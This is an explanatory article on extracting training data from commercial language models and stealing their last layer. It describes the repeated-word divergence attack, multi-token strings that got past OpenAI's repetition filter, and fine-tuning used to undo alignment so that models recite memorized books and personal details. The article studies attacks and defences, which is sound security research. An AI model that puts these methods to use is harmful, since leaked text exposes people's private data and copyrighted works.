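# Do API patches last against training-data extraction and logit-based model stealing?

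## Where a provider can intervene, and what counts as a lasting fix

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run their commercial models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive text in return. The companies keep these models' weights, the billions of numbers set during training, private, and usually the training documents too.

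Training-data extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces passages of its training text, and model stealing means working out a model's weights from its answers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released openly. Researchers have also carried out both attacks through APIs. In 2023 some of the same researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product, by asking it to repeat a single word forever, and in 2024 some of them computed the last layer of two OpenAI models for under 20 dollars. Providers responded by filtering prompts and restricting the numbers their APIs return. How long such a patch lasts depends a good deal on where in the system it acts.

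### From prompt to text

When a request arrives, the provider's software first puts the customer's message into a fixed format that adds a system prompt and markers separating the user's words from the model's. The customer cannot change this format. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, give this as one reason older extraction methods, which fed raw snippets of text to a model, did not carry over to chatbots. The software then splits the formatted text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which contains about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4.

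The layers of the network turn this sequence of tokens into one list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length, the hidden dimension, roughly indicates the model's size and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA models. The model then multiplies the hidden vector by a final layer of weights, the output projection matrix, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the whole model as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector and W is the output projection matrix.

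Softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only three tokens and gave them the logits 2, 1 and 0 as continuations of "The cat sat on the". The three powers of e add up to 11.107, and the rest follows by division:

| Token | Logit | e to that power | Probability | Logprob |
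|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| sofa | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The last column holds the log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability. The differences between logprobs are the same as the differences between the logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the table's last two columns, so someone who has the logprobs can work out the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

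The software now draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "mat" about two times in three. A temperature setting divides the logits before the probabilities are computed. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.867 and the output becomes more predictable. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches its length limit.

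Some APIs let customers see and change parts of this process. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the logprobs of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The limit was five in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). Another option, logit bias, adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of tokens the customer picks, and OpenAI still offers it on some models. In the example, a bias of 3 on "roof" changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, which moves "roof" from last place to first with a probability of 0.665. A customer who could see only the top token's logprob would then see the logprob of "roof", which was previously hidden.

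### Memorization is in the weights, extraction in the output

Training pushes a model to give high probability to each next token in its training documents. As Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020, memorizing what follows every passage would be the perfect solution to this task. Real models memorize far less than that, but they do store some passages. Cooper (*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where the model's weights hold the text in some form, from extraction, where the text appears in the model's outputs. Extracted text must already be stored in the model, but models also store a good deal of text that does not appear in their outputs.

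*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, would reproduce each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* after seeing the 50 tokens before it. The paper also scored a later book by the same author, which the model could not have trained on, and treated its highest score as the most that guessing without memorization could reach. Stretches covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than that. But stretches covering only 12.3% of the novel had at least a 95% chance of being reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts each.

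If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then n attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The ceiling for this novel was about 10⁻²¹. A stretch at that level needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and comes out within a realistic number of queries.

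A match between output and training text does not prove memorization, because a model can also guess the text or copy it from the prompt. A chatbot given the opening sentence of *Harry Potter* and asked to repeat it will do so whether or not its weights contain the book. To guard against false positives, researchers usually count a verbatim match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, about 37 words. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible sentences, so coincidence quickly becomes implausible as a match gets longer.

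Cooper and colleagues measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the exact words. For 10-token continuations, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so prediction alone would account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% was text that had been in the training data after all.

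The standard is conservative and misses copies with small changes. *Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), accepts near-verbatim copies if they are long enough that memorization is by far the most likely explanation. That seems the right tradeoff for whole books, where one changed comma would otherwise break a match thousands of words long.

### Eight places to act

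A provider can intervene first in the training data, by leaving out sensitive documents or removing duplicates. OpenAI removed duplicate documents before training GPT-2, but the model still reproduced passages that appeared in only one document. Differentially private training mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can influence the weights, but it takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate. These measures come too late for a model already on sale. They also don't protect its last layer, because the way the model computes its outputs reveals information about that layer regardless of the training data.

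After training, a company can alter the weights to erase particular passages or to disguise the shape of the last layer. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small so that its hidden dimension of 768 looked like 1,024 to an attacker. Changing the weights is the only way to remove memorized text from a finished model. But an edit doesn't remove passages nobody thought to target, and an incomplete edit may only make a passage harder to extract.

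Alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse some requests, changes what the model outputs but can leave the memorized text in place. Nasr and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the aligned model they tested as ChatGPT, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, and only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to 50-token passages copied from web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model presumably of similar size without the chat alignment. Less memorization doesn't explain the gap, because their other attacks got the aligned model to emit more training text than the instruct model had.

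An input filter checks the prompt before the model runs, and an output filter checks the text before the customer gets it. Both are fairly easy to add and leave the weights untouched. An input filter does not block prompts it fails to match. An output filter is better placed because it acts on the leaked text whatever prompt produced it, but it catches only copies close enough to its reference texts. For one passage in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy within five token edits was 0.86. A filter that looked only for exact copies of the whole passage would have missed these near-copies.

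API parameters matter mainly for model stealing, since memorized text appears in ordinary output and extracting it needs no special option. To limit model stealing, a provider can return fewer logprobs or none, drop logit bias, or refuse requests that combine the two. These restrictions don't change the structure that the attack on the last layer exploits, in which the hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits computed from it.

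A fine-tuning API lets customers train a provider's model further on their own examples. This training can undo the model's alignment. The provider can screen the examples, limit who may use the service, or close it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve version in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organizations that had never used it, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

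The last option is the terms of use, which don't change the software but give a provider grounds to act against a customer once it detects an attack. Detecting the attack is the hard part. OpenAI invites businesses that build on its API to send a stable identifier for each of their users, to help it find people who break its usage policies. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues warned that systems for detecting malicious patterns of queries are often vulnerable to attack themselves.

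### When a patch lasts

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post by the discoverers of the repeated-word attack, borrows a distinction from software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is one particular attack on it. For instance, some websites paste whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command that deletes a table. A firewall that blocks any request containing "drop table" stops that exploit, but the website still pastes in what visitors type, so other commands still work.

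Applied to language models, the distinction gives three things a patch can do. It can remove the cause, the property of the model or interface that makes the leak possible. It can close a route, one way of making the leak happen. Or it can raise the attacker's cost. A single patch may do more than one of these. For example, Carlini and colleagues found their attack ten times cheaper when they could use both logit bias and logprobs, so refusing requests that combine them closes the cheapest route to the last layer and raises the cost tenfold. The attack would still be inexpensive for the two small models whose last layers cost under 20 dollars together. For a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, where they estimated 8,000 dollars, the increase might deter all but a determined rival.

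Whether a patch lasts depends on whether someone can still get the same information, by what method, with how much money or compute, and from which version of the model. The amount needed is set by the best method so far, and a new method can reduce it sharply. Cooper and colleagues report that one decoding procedure extracts low-probability passages with about as much compute as generating 20 samples, where plain sampling would need vastly more. The version matters because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. The repeated-word attack worked on gpt-3.5-turbo and failed on GPT-4, while fine-tuning made training data extractable from both.

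By this test, the fact that a published prompt no longer works is weak evidence of a lasting fix. When 404 Media, a technology news site, tried to replicate the repeated-word attack, ChatGPT denied the request, which shows only that one prompt failed on one product at one time. A single failure would mean little even without a patch, because Nasr and colleagues found that some repeated words drew out training text over 164 times more often than others. Someone who tested only an ineffective word in the summer of 2023 could have concluded that ChatGPT was safe. Long use without incident is also weak evidence. Nasr and colleagues roughly estimated that people had probably spent more than a billion hours with ChatGPT, and as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed how much training text it could emit. A stronger test is to take passages that one attack has already extracted and try to extract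 them with a different attack, as Nasr and colleagues did with fine-tuning.

Retiring a model doesn't repair it either, because its weights stay the same. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the models in the best-known extraction experiments. After shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments to check whether the patches would have held. OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity after that date. A successor has different weights and may well have trained on much of the same web text, so it needs its own test.

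Retiring a model helps more against model stealing than against training-data extraction, because a model's hidden dimension is worth little once nobody runs the model. Carlini and colleagues published the sizes of OpenAI's older ada and babbage models partly because OpenAI had deprecated them. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, which was still in service.

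## The repeated-word attack and the filters against it, 2023 to 2025

When Nasr and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with random snippets of web text, the usual test for memorization at the time, the model appeared to have memorized very little. Only 0.02% of its output was copied, about 10,000 of 50 million tokens, which is enough for at most 200 passages of 50 tokens. Even OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a higher rate, 0.031%.

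*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports a second test. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest training passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had emitted under their new attack, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and had the model continue from there. It produced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the instruct model, so chat training had hidden the passages without removing them.

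### Repeating one word until the model diverges

The new attack was to ask ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model did so several hundred times and then began to write unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues call an output divergent when the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and keeps generating. They think divergence makes the model stop acting as a chat assistant and return to continuing text from the web, which it learned to do first.

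Most of the divergent text was nonsense, but a small part of it was copied from training data. To find that part without knowing what OpenAI had trained on, the researchers merged four public training datasets into a 9-terabyte corpus. They indexed it so that a computer could find any string by repeatedly halving the range to search. The corpus was probably the decisive step, because others had already seen the odd behaviour without recognizing the output as training data. Security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox had seen repeated text derail OpenAI's models in April 2023, and other people had come across the behaviour by early August.

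The researchers spent about $200 on queries and extracted 27,171 unique passages that met the 50-token standard, at less than a cent each. This count comes from the version they presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The 2023 preprint reported "over 10,000" for the same budget. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Other passages included complete poems, code, and the contact details of real people. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained personal information that the researchers also found in their corpus.

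These numbers are lower bounds, because text missing from the corpus could not count as a match. The researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine and found 150 of them on the web, only 70 of which had matched the corpus. They found 27,171 passages in all, but the total that an attacker with more money could have extracted is much less certain. More than 93% of the passages turned up only once, which suggests that many others had not turned up at all. A standard statistical estimate from such counts gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but Nasr and colleagues distrusted that figure because they had far too few extractions for a reliable estimate. They guessed that the total was hundreds of millions of sequences, about a gigabyte of text, by extrapolating from an open model they had sampled much more heavily and assuming that ChatGPT would behave like it.

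The attack worked far less well on other models. All 12 open models that the researchers tested diverged, but almost never into memorized text: the rate was below 0.14% of cases for LLaMA 65B and below 0.05% for two smaller models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, and 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs came from training data, compared with about 3% for gpt-3.5-turbo. The Gemini passages came from 23 documents, and the test cost $113. A patch may therefore reduce how often a model diverges without reducing how much memorized text it produces when it does, or the reverse.

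### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Nasr and colleagues measured when divergence happened but could not explain why. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of repeating a single-token word once more fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after about 250 repetitions. They suspected that a long run of one word acts like the marker that separates documents in training, which a model learns to treat as a signal to ignore everything before it and start afresh. OpenAI doesn't let customers insert the marker itself.

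Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025) found a mechanism in open models that supports much of this guess. It involves attention, the operation by which each layer of the network updates a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. In many models, the later layers put a disproportionate share of the weight on the first token. Researchers call a token that receives this much weight an attention sink. Having a sink seems to help the model write fluently, because the weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and must add up to one even when no earlier word matters much.

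The model must recognize the first token to treat it specially. In LLaMA 2, the open model that Yona and colleagues studied most closely, the first layer attends more strongly to other tokens than to the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, so its vector differs from the others. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to that difference by adding very large values to the vector, which cause later layers to attend to the token.

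Repeating a word many times triggers this detector by mistake. Suppose a prompt consists of 5 ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one word. The copies all contribute the same vector to the average. If every token received an equal score, the ordinary tokens would hold half the weight when n is 5, but only 0.5% when n is 995. The average would then be almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Real scores are unequal but bounded, so the ordinary tokens still lose their influence as n grows. Yona and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole network, in which the last copy's vector converges to the vector of a single copy with nothing before it. The model marks each repeated word as if it were a first token, and the repeated words become attention sinks too.

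To test this, the researchers switched off the neurons, and the abnormally large values on the repeated words shrank. Other models had similar neurons but needed different amounts of repetition, about 450 times in LLaMA 1 7B, 1,000 in LLaMA 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words never produced the effect in LLaMA 2. That fits the uneven results with ChatGPT, although nobody outside OpenAI can check it for the same neurons.

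The mechanism explains why a model stops repeating but not why some of what follows is training text, and Yona and colleagues say this link remains unclear. Their example of a leak, from the open model Pythia 12B, was a paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing and would fail the 50-token standard.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied what happens just before memorized text appears. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token by its entropy, the sum of −p · log p over all tokens in the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability. For the three-token example of "mat", "sofa" and "roof", the entropy is 1.20 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 bits for three equally likely tokens. Ko and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B 500 different repetition prompts, and it diverged on 78% of them. Memorized text came only after the entropy had spiked and stayed high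 for a run of tokens. When the model kept repeating or drifted into nonsense, any rise in entropy was smaller or shorter.

An experiment that induced uncertainty directly supports its link to leakage more strongly than the correlation alone. Repetition prompts drew a verbatim 50-token match from Llama 2 70B in 0.2% of outputs, compared with 22.2% for prompts that Ko and colleagues had optimized to keep the model uncertain. That optimization requires access to the weights, but strings of random tokens reached 10.8%, so a good part of the gain needed no optimization. Ko and colleagues regard sustained uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak. If they are right, repetition is only one, rather inefficient, way to put a model into a state where it may recite training data.

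### The filters of late 2023 and January 2024

OpenAI, which had known of the attack since August 2023, responded in both its chat product and its API. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violating OpenAI's terms of service and content policy. The flag works only when such a request is recognized, and there are other ways to give a model a long run of identical tokens.

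OpenAI began to reject API prompts that contained many copies of one token. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a post on Dropbox's engineering blog, dates the start of this filter to around November 2023, when the attack was published. The first refusal shown in the post is from 4 January 2024.

The filter closely matched the published attack. Nasr and colleagues had reported in the preprint that only single-token words caused divergence. When asked to repeat a word of two or three tokens, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still more than 99% likely to continue correctly after several thousand repetitions. On that evidence, a check for single repeated tokens would have been enough.

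Breitenbach and Wood found that it wasn't. They use OpenAI's models in Dropbox's products and were carrying out a routine security review when one of them came by chance on a two-token string that still worked. What they observed that month shows how quickly the block moved:

| Date in 2024 | Request to the API | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | One token, repeated many times, to GPT-3.5 | Refused |
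| 8 January | A two-token string, repeated 2,048 times, to GPT-3.5 | Divergence, with text from a software manual |
| 9 January | Another two-token string, repeated 12,000 times, to GPT-4 | Divergence, with a passage from the Bible |
| 29 January | The string of 8 January, to GPT-4 | Refused |
| 29 January | An instruction to repeat a two-word phrase forever, to GPT-4 | Accepted, then stopped by a time limit |

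The last two rows concern different defences. Five days after Dropbox reported the gap, OpenAI widened the filter to cover repeated strings of several tokens. The instruction to repeat a phrase forever contained the phrase only once, so the filter had no repetition to find. A new limit on how long a request could run stopped it instead. Earlier in the month, GPT-4 had answered the same instruction with more than 10,700 tokens of faithful repetition in under ten minutes. Breitenbach and Wood had complained about the cost of such requests, which an attacker could use to tie up a service. A time limit deals with that problem but doesn't prevent a model from diverging before the time is up.

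The faithful repetition also helps reconcile Dropbox's findings with the preprint. Nasr and colleagues had asked the model to produce the repetitions itself, and it kept repeating two-token words without diverging. Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of repetitions into the prompt. The preprint's claim that multi-token words "never" cause divergence was too strong, and a filter based on it let through repeated multi-token strings that could. Cooper, a co-author of the preprint, later softened the claim in a doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which describes strings of two or three tokens as "more variable" in causing divergence.

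It is harder to tell how much training data came through that gap. The output from GPT-3.5 matched the public documentation of jq, a command-line program, in four separate spans of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, all shorter than 50. Breitenbach and Wood argue that a match of more than 100 consecutive tokens is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The four spans total 112 tokens, but unmatched text separates them. The example would not count as a match under the standard that produced the count of 27,171.

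Memorization of training data is by far the most likely explanation for Dropbox's four spans, even though the example doesn't qualify as extraction under the strict 50-token rule. Nasr and colleagues were deliberately cautious in setting that threshold. They compared large training datasets with news articles written after the datasets were complete, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that number. Two of Dropbox's spans, of 43 and 37 tokens, are well beyond 25, and all four come from the same document.

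The GPT-4 example is longer but weaker in another respect. The model produced twelve verses of the Book of Genesis, close to the English Standard Version of 2016 but not identical to it. Breitenbach and Wood don't give the length of the longest exact match. A near-copy that long can hardly be a coincidence, so it would probably count under a near-verbatim standard. But the Bible is among the most widely reproduced texts, and one would expect a large model to have memorized it. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the same route could extract a stranger's email signature, the sort of text ChatGPT emitted in 2023. The prompt also didn't produce the passage every time.

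Still, the passage had some value as evidence about GPT-4, on which the original attack had failed. Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 directly for the known versions of one of the verses and could not get the same wording, so the repetition had produced wording that ordinary questions did not. OpenAI confirmed that both examples were training-data extraction vulnerabilities. Together they are good evidence that the single-token filter blocked one route but left a similar one open. They don't measure how much text that route could yield, and nobody repeated the 200-dollar experiment with it before the block widened.

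The filters also rejected requests from people who weren't attacking anything. In the thread *Repetitive prompt error 400* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who was extracting information from scraped web pages reported that the API had begun to reject some of them for "repetitive patterns". Another developer, in *openAI API Error*, got the same error with speech transcripts because the transcription software turned a weak audio signal into long strings of repeated letters. In a third thread, *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History*, the user asks the model to write "hello" 200 times, and it does. The software sends that answer back with the next message as part of the conversation history, and the filter rejects it, so the conversation can't continue.

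These individual complaints don't show how often the filter misfired, but they do show why OpenAI could widen it only so far. Repetition is a crude sign of an attack because web pages, transcripts and the model's own answers also contain it. Each extension of the rule to looser kinds of repetition would have blocked more ordinary work.

### Patching the model instead of the prompt

Yona and colleagues found that the first layer of LLaMA 2 sorts many tokens into groups and processes each group in a separate part of the layer. A sequence of different tokens from one group can therefore set off the same false alarm as a single repeated token. They point out that a filter that looks for repeats would miss such sequences. The grouping may also explain why some strings of several tokens worked for Dropbox and others didn't, but this is a guess, since the grouping differs between models and GPT-4's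 is unknown. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often their sequences led to memorized text.

Yona and colleagues propose changing the model instead. At every position after the first, their patch fixes the output of the neuron that creates the attention sink at its value for an ordinary token. The first token keeps its special role, but repeated words can no longer acquire it. LLaMA 2 7B's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral 7B lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five, and LLaMA 1 lost 1.8 points on a test of truthfulness. They call these changes negligible, which seems fair for the two LLaMA models and a little generous for Mistral.

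A provider could apply such a patch to its own model without the customer noticing, and it would act on any prompt that works through the same neuron, whatever its wording. This is an advantage over the filters of January 2024. The patch comes closer than they did to the cause of divergence, but the leaks also depend on memorized text, which the patch leaves in the model. Yona and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully fix the underlying weakness, because any model that reads text in order and averages over what came before will have trouble telling very long repetitions apart. They support the claim that the patch stops leaks with a few examples and don't count the passages extracted before and after it.

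### Divergence in later models

In the ICLR version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues wrote that their particular attack no longer worked but that the general problem of divergence remained. Google's later figures for its Gemini models support the second claim.

Two years after OpenAI tried to filter out divergence, Google's newer models diverged in most of Google's own tests. Google prompted them 3,750 times, 30 times for each of 125 single-token characters, and published the results in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%, compared with the 44% that Nasr and colleagues had found for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a model didn't diverge, it had often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request.

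The divergence test extracted much less from these models. About 0.2% of the text they emitted after diverging matched training data, and the matches were often boilerplate code or web content. The models may have memorized less. Google also took more than 700,000 documents from its training data, gave each model 50 tokens of a document, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models did this much less often than Google's earlier ones. This kind of test can undercount memorization in an aligned model, as the 3.5% result for gpt-3.5-turbo showed, so a low rate doesn't prove that the models haven't memorized the text. But the result agrees with that of the divergence test, which has different weaknesses.

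The 0.2% figure is ten times the 0.02% that made gpt-3.5-turbo appear to leak almost no memorized text in 2023, and roughly a fifteenth of what that model emitted under the repeated-word attack. Google's test used only single characters, and with ChatGPT the choice of word had changed the yield more than a hundredfold. Google measured the yield of the 2023 attack on its 2025 models, not how much memorized text those models could emit after diverging in some other way.

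## Fine-tuning as a way around alignment, 2024 to 2026

A prompt filter can block only attacks that appear in the prompt. A customer who pays for fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and may then be able to extract training data with a few words of ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues tried this in late 2023 and early 2024, in the same project as the repeated-word attack. Other researchers had already used fine-tuning APIs to make aligned models produce harmful content, but not training data.

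### Why a little training brings back the old behaviour

Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a document continues. Alignment leaves that ability in the weights and teaches the model to do something else inside the chat format. Given the opening words of a well-known children's book, a model fresh from pretraining will probably continue the book. An aligned model that finds the same words in a user's message replies to them, perhaps with a remark about the author.

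A fine-tuning customer supplies pairs of a user message and the reply the model should give. The provider's software computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the reply and adjusts the weights to raise it. Nasr and colleagues used 1,000 pairs at a time. In each pair, the message was the first four to six tokens of a document and the reply was the whole document. The software puts these messages into the usual chat format, so the model learns to continue a text in that format too.

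An invented example suggests why 1,000 pairs can be enough. An aligned model has memorized a 50-token passage. When a user sends the opening words, the model gives a probability of only 0.001 to starting the passage instead of answering. Once it has started, it gives each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 0.9. Training measures the error on a token as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so the first token contributes an error of 6.9 and the other 49 together contribute 5.2. More than half of the error therefore comes from the switch from answering to reciting. Every pair trains that same switch, so all the pairs push the weights the same way.

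With an unfamiliar passage, the model might give the later tokens a probability of 0.2 each. Their errors would add up to 79, and the decision to continue would account for only 8% of the total. Most of the training would teach the model the wording of that one passage, which doesn't help with others. If this is right, text that a model has already memorized should make better training material than text it hasn't.

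### Three dollars for gpt-3.5-turbo, thirty for GPT-4

Nasr and colleagues compared fine-tuning on 1,000 documents sampled from The Pile, a public collection of training text, with fine-tuning on 1,000 passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo. They sent each tuned model random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected 1,000 outputs, and looked for 50-token passages that also appeared in their 9-terabyte corpus. They ignored any passage from the fine-tuning material, since the model could have learned it there. The table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to the remaining passages.

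| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on documents from The Pile | Tuned on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

Fine-tuning cost Nasr and colleagues $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for GPT-4, which OpenAI let them tune under a limited access programme. After gpt-3.5-turbo was tuned on the extracted passages, nearly a quarter of its outputs contained memorized text, up from about three in a thousand. The share of memorized tokens rose 210-fold, from 0.08% to 16.87%. That ratio is uncertain because the baseline rests on three outputs, and their much larger test of the untuned model had given 0.02%. The rates after tuning are more reliable, and 16.87% is almost six times the rate they had reached with the repeated-word attack.

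Fine-tuning extracted memorized text from both models at similar rates. The GPT-4 result is more informative because the repeated-word attack had failed on that model.

The extracted passages worked about four times as well as documents from The Pile on gpt-3.5-turbo, and a little over twice as well on GPT-4. This fits the idea that memorized text is better training material. That idea would also explain the smaller advantage on GPT-4, because the passages came from gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had presumably not memorized all of them. But the two sets of text also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show why the extracted passages worked better.

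Fine-tuning was the poorer method for extracting contact details. An automated search found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs from the repeated-word attack, but in only three outputs from the tuned gpt-3.5-turbo and two from the tuned GPT-4. The memorized passages had a median length of about 500 characters, and the longest had 2,610. The researchers' limit of 512 tokens per output may have cut some of them short.

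Random snippets show that a model leaks training data, but an attacker may want a particular document. Nasr and colleagues therefore tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on longer prompts, gave it between a quarter and three quarters of a document, and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched exactly. On the first test set, extracted passages that they had kept out of the tuning data, the tuned model continued more than 75% correctly. In a similar test, the untuned chat model had continued 3.5% correctly and the instruct model, which has no chat alignment, 75%. A few dollars of training therefore brought the chat model back to about the instruct model's level.

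Those were easy cases, because gpt-3.5-turbo had emitted all of those passages before. With excerpts from published books and toxic documents from The Pile, the rate was 4% for 50 tokens and 2.5% for 75. The researchers didn't know which of these texts OpenAI had trained on, so a failure could mean that the model had never seen the text. GPT-4 reproduced more of them, as well as portions of several *New York Times* articles. Unlike the repeated-word attack, this one let an attacker ask for a chosen text, but the attacker had to have a good part of it already, since the prompts averaged 315 tokens for the books and 427 for the toxic documents.

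Meta published Llama 2 70B both with and without chat training, so Nasr and colleagues could compare the two versions, which they couldn't do with the OpenAI models. When the prompts were Wikipedia snippets, 4.11% of the tokens from the base model were memorized, compared with none from the chat model. Fine-tuning raised the chat model's rate to 1.44% at best, about a third of the base model's. They suggest that the weights still hold memorized text that their method cannot easily reach. The fine-tuning data may also have suited Llama 2 poorly, since it came from ChatGPT. In either case, the amount of memorized text that a fine-tuned model emits is a lower bound on how much it has memorized.

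### From passages to novels

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) applied fine-tuning to whole books and to newer models. They tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with public weights, on Thinking Machines Lab's training platform, Tinker.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into prose, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might plausibly want done. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one in about half as many words. In each training pair, the message contained the summary and the author's name, and the reply was the original excerpt. After tuning, they sent the models summaries of a book held out of the training material and collected 100 outputs for each summary. These prompts contained no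 long stretch of the book, whereas the targeted tests of Nasr and colleagues had supplied the real beginning of a document.

The tests covered 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami. Learning Murakami's style would not help a model reproduce a passage by George R. R. Martin.

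The tuned models nevertheless reproduced long passages of Martin's work. Without tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words of any of the 81 books. After training on Murakami, it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in a single output and 444 of *A Game of Thrones*. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 452 words of *A Game of Thrones*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 445 of *Sapiens*. In Liu and colleagues' per-book results, the tuned GPT-4o produced at least one run of 50 or more consecutive words, well above the 50-token standard, for 54 of the 81 books.

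The choice of training author made little difference. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training author and test book and got results close to those with Murakami. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, but training on machine-written children's stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training text must overlap with what the model read in pretraining. The models almost certainly read Woolf's novels then, but not the synthetic stories. This agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found when they trained on memorized passages.

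As with Llama 2, an open model shows what the closed ones hide. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Extraction of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | High |
| Instruction-tuned model | Close to that of untuned GPT-4o |
| Instruction-tuned model, then trained on Murakami | Most of the base model's level |

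The re-tuned version also reproduced much of two French novels, although it was re-tuned only on English text. This sequence is the best direct evidence in either study that alignment had suppressed the books without removing them from the model.

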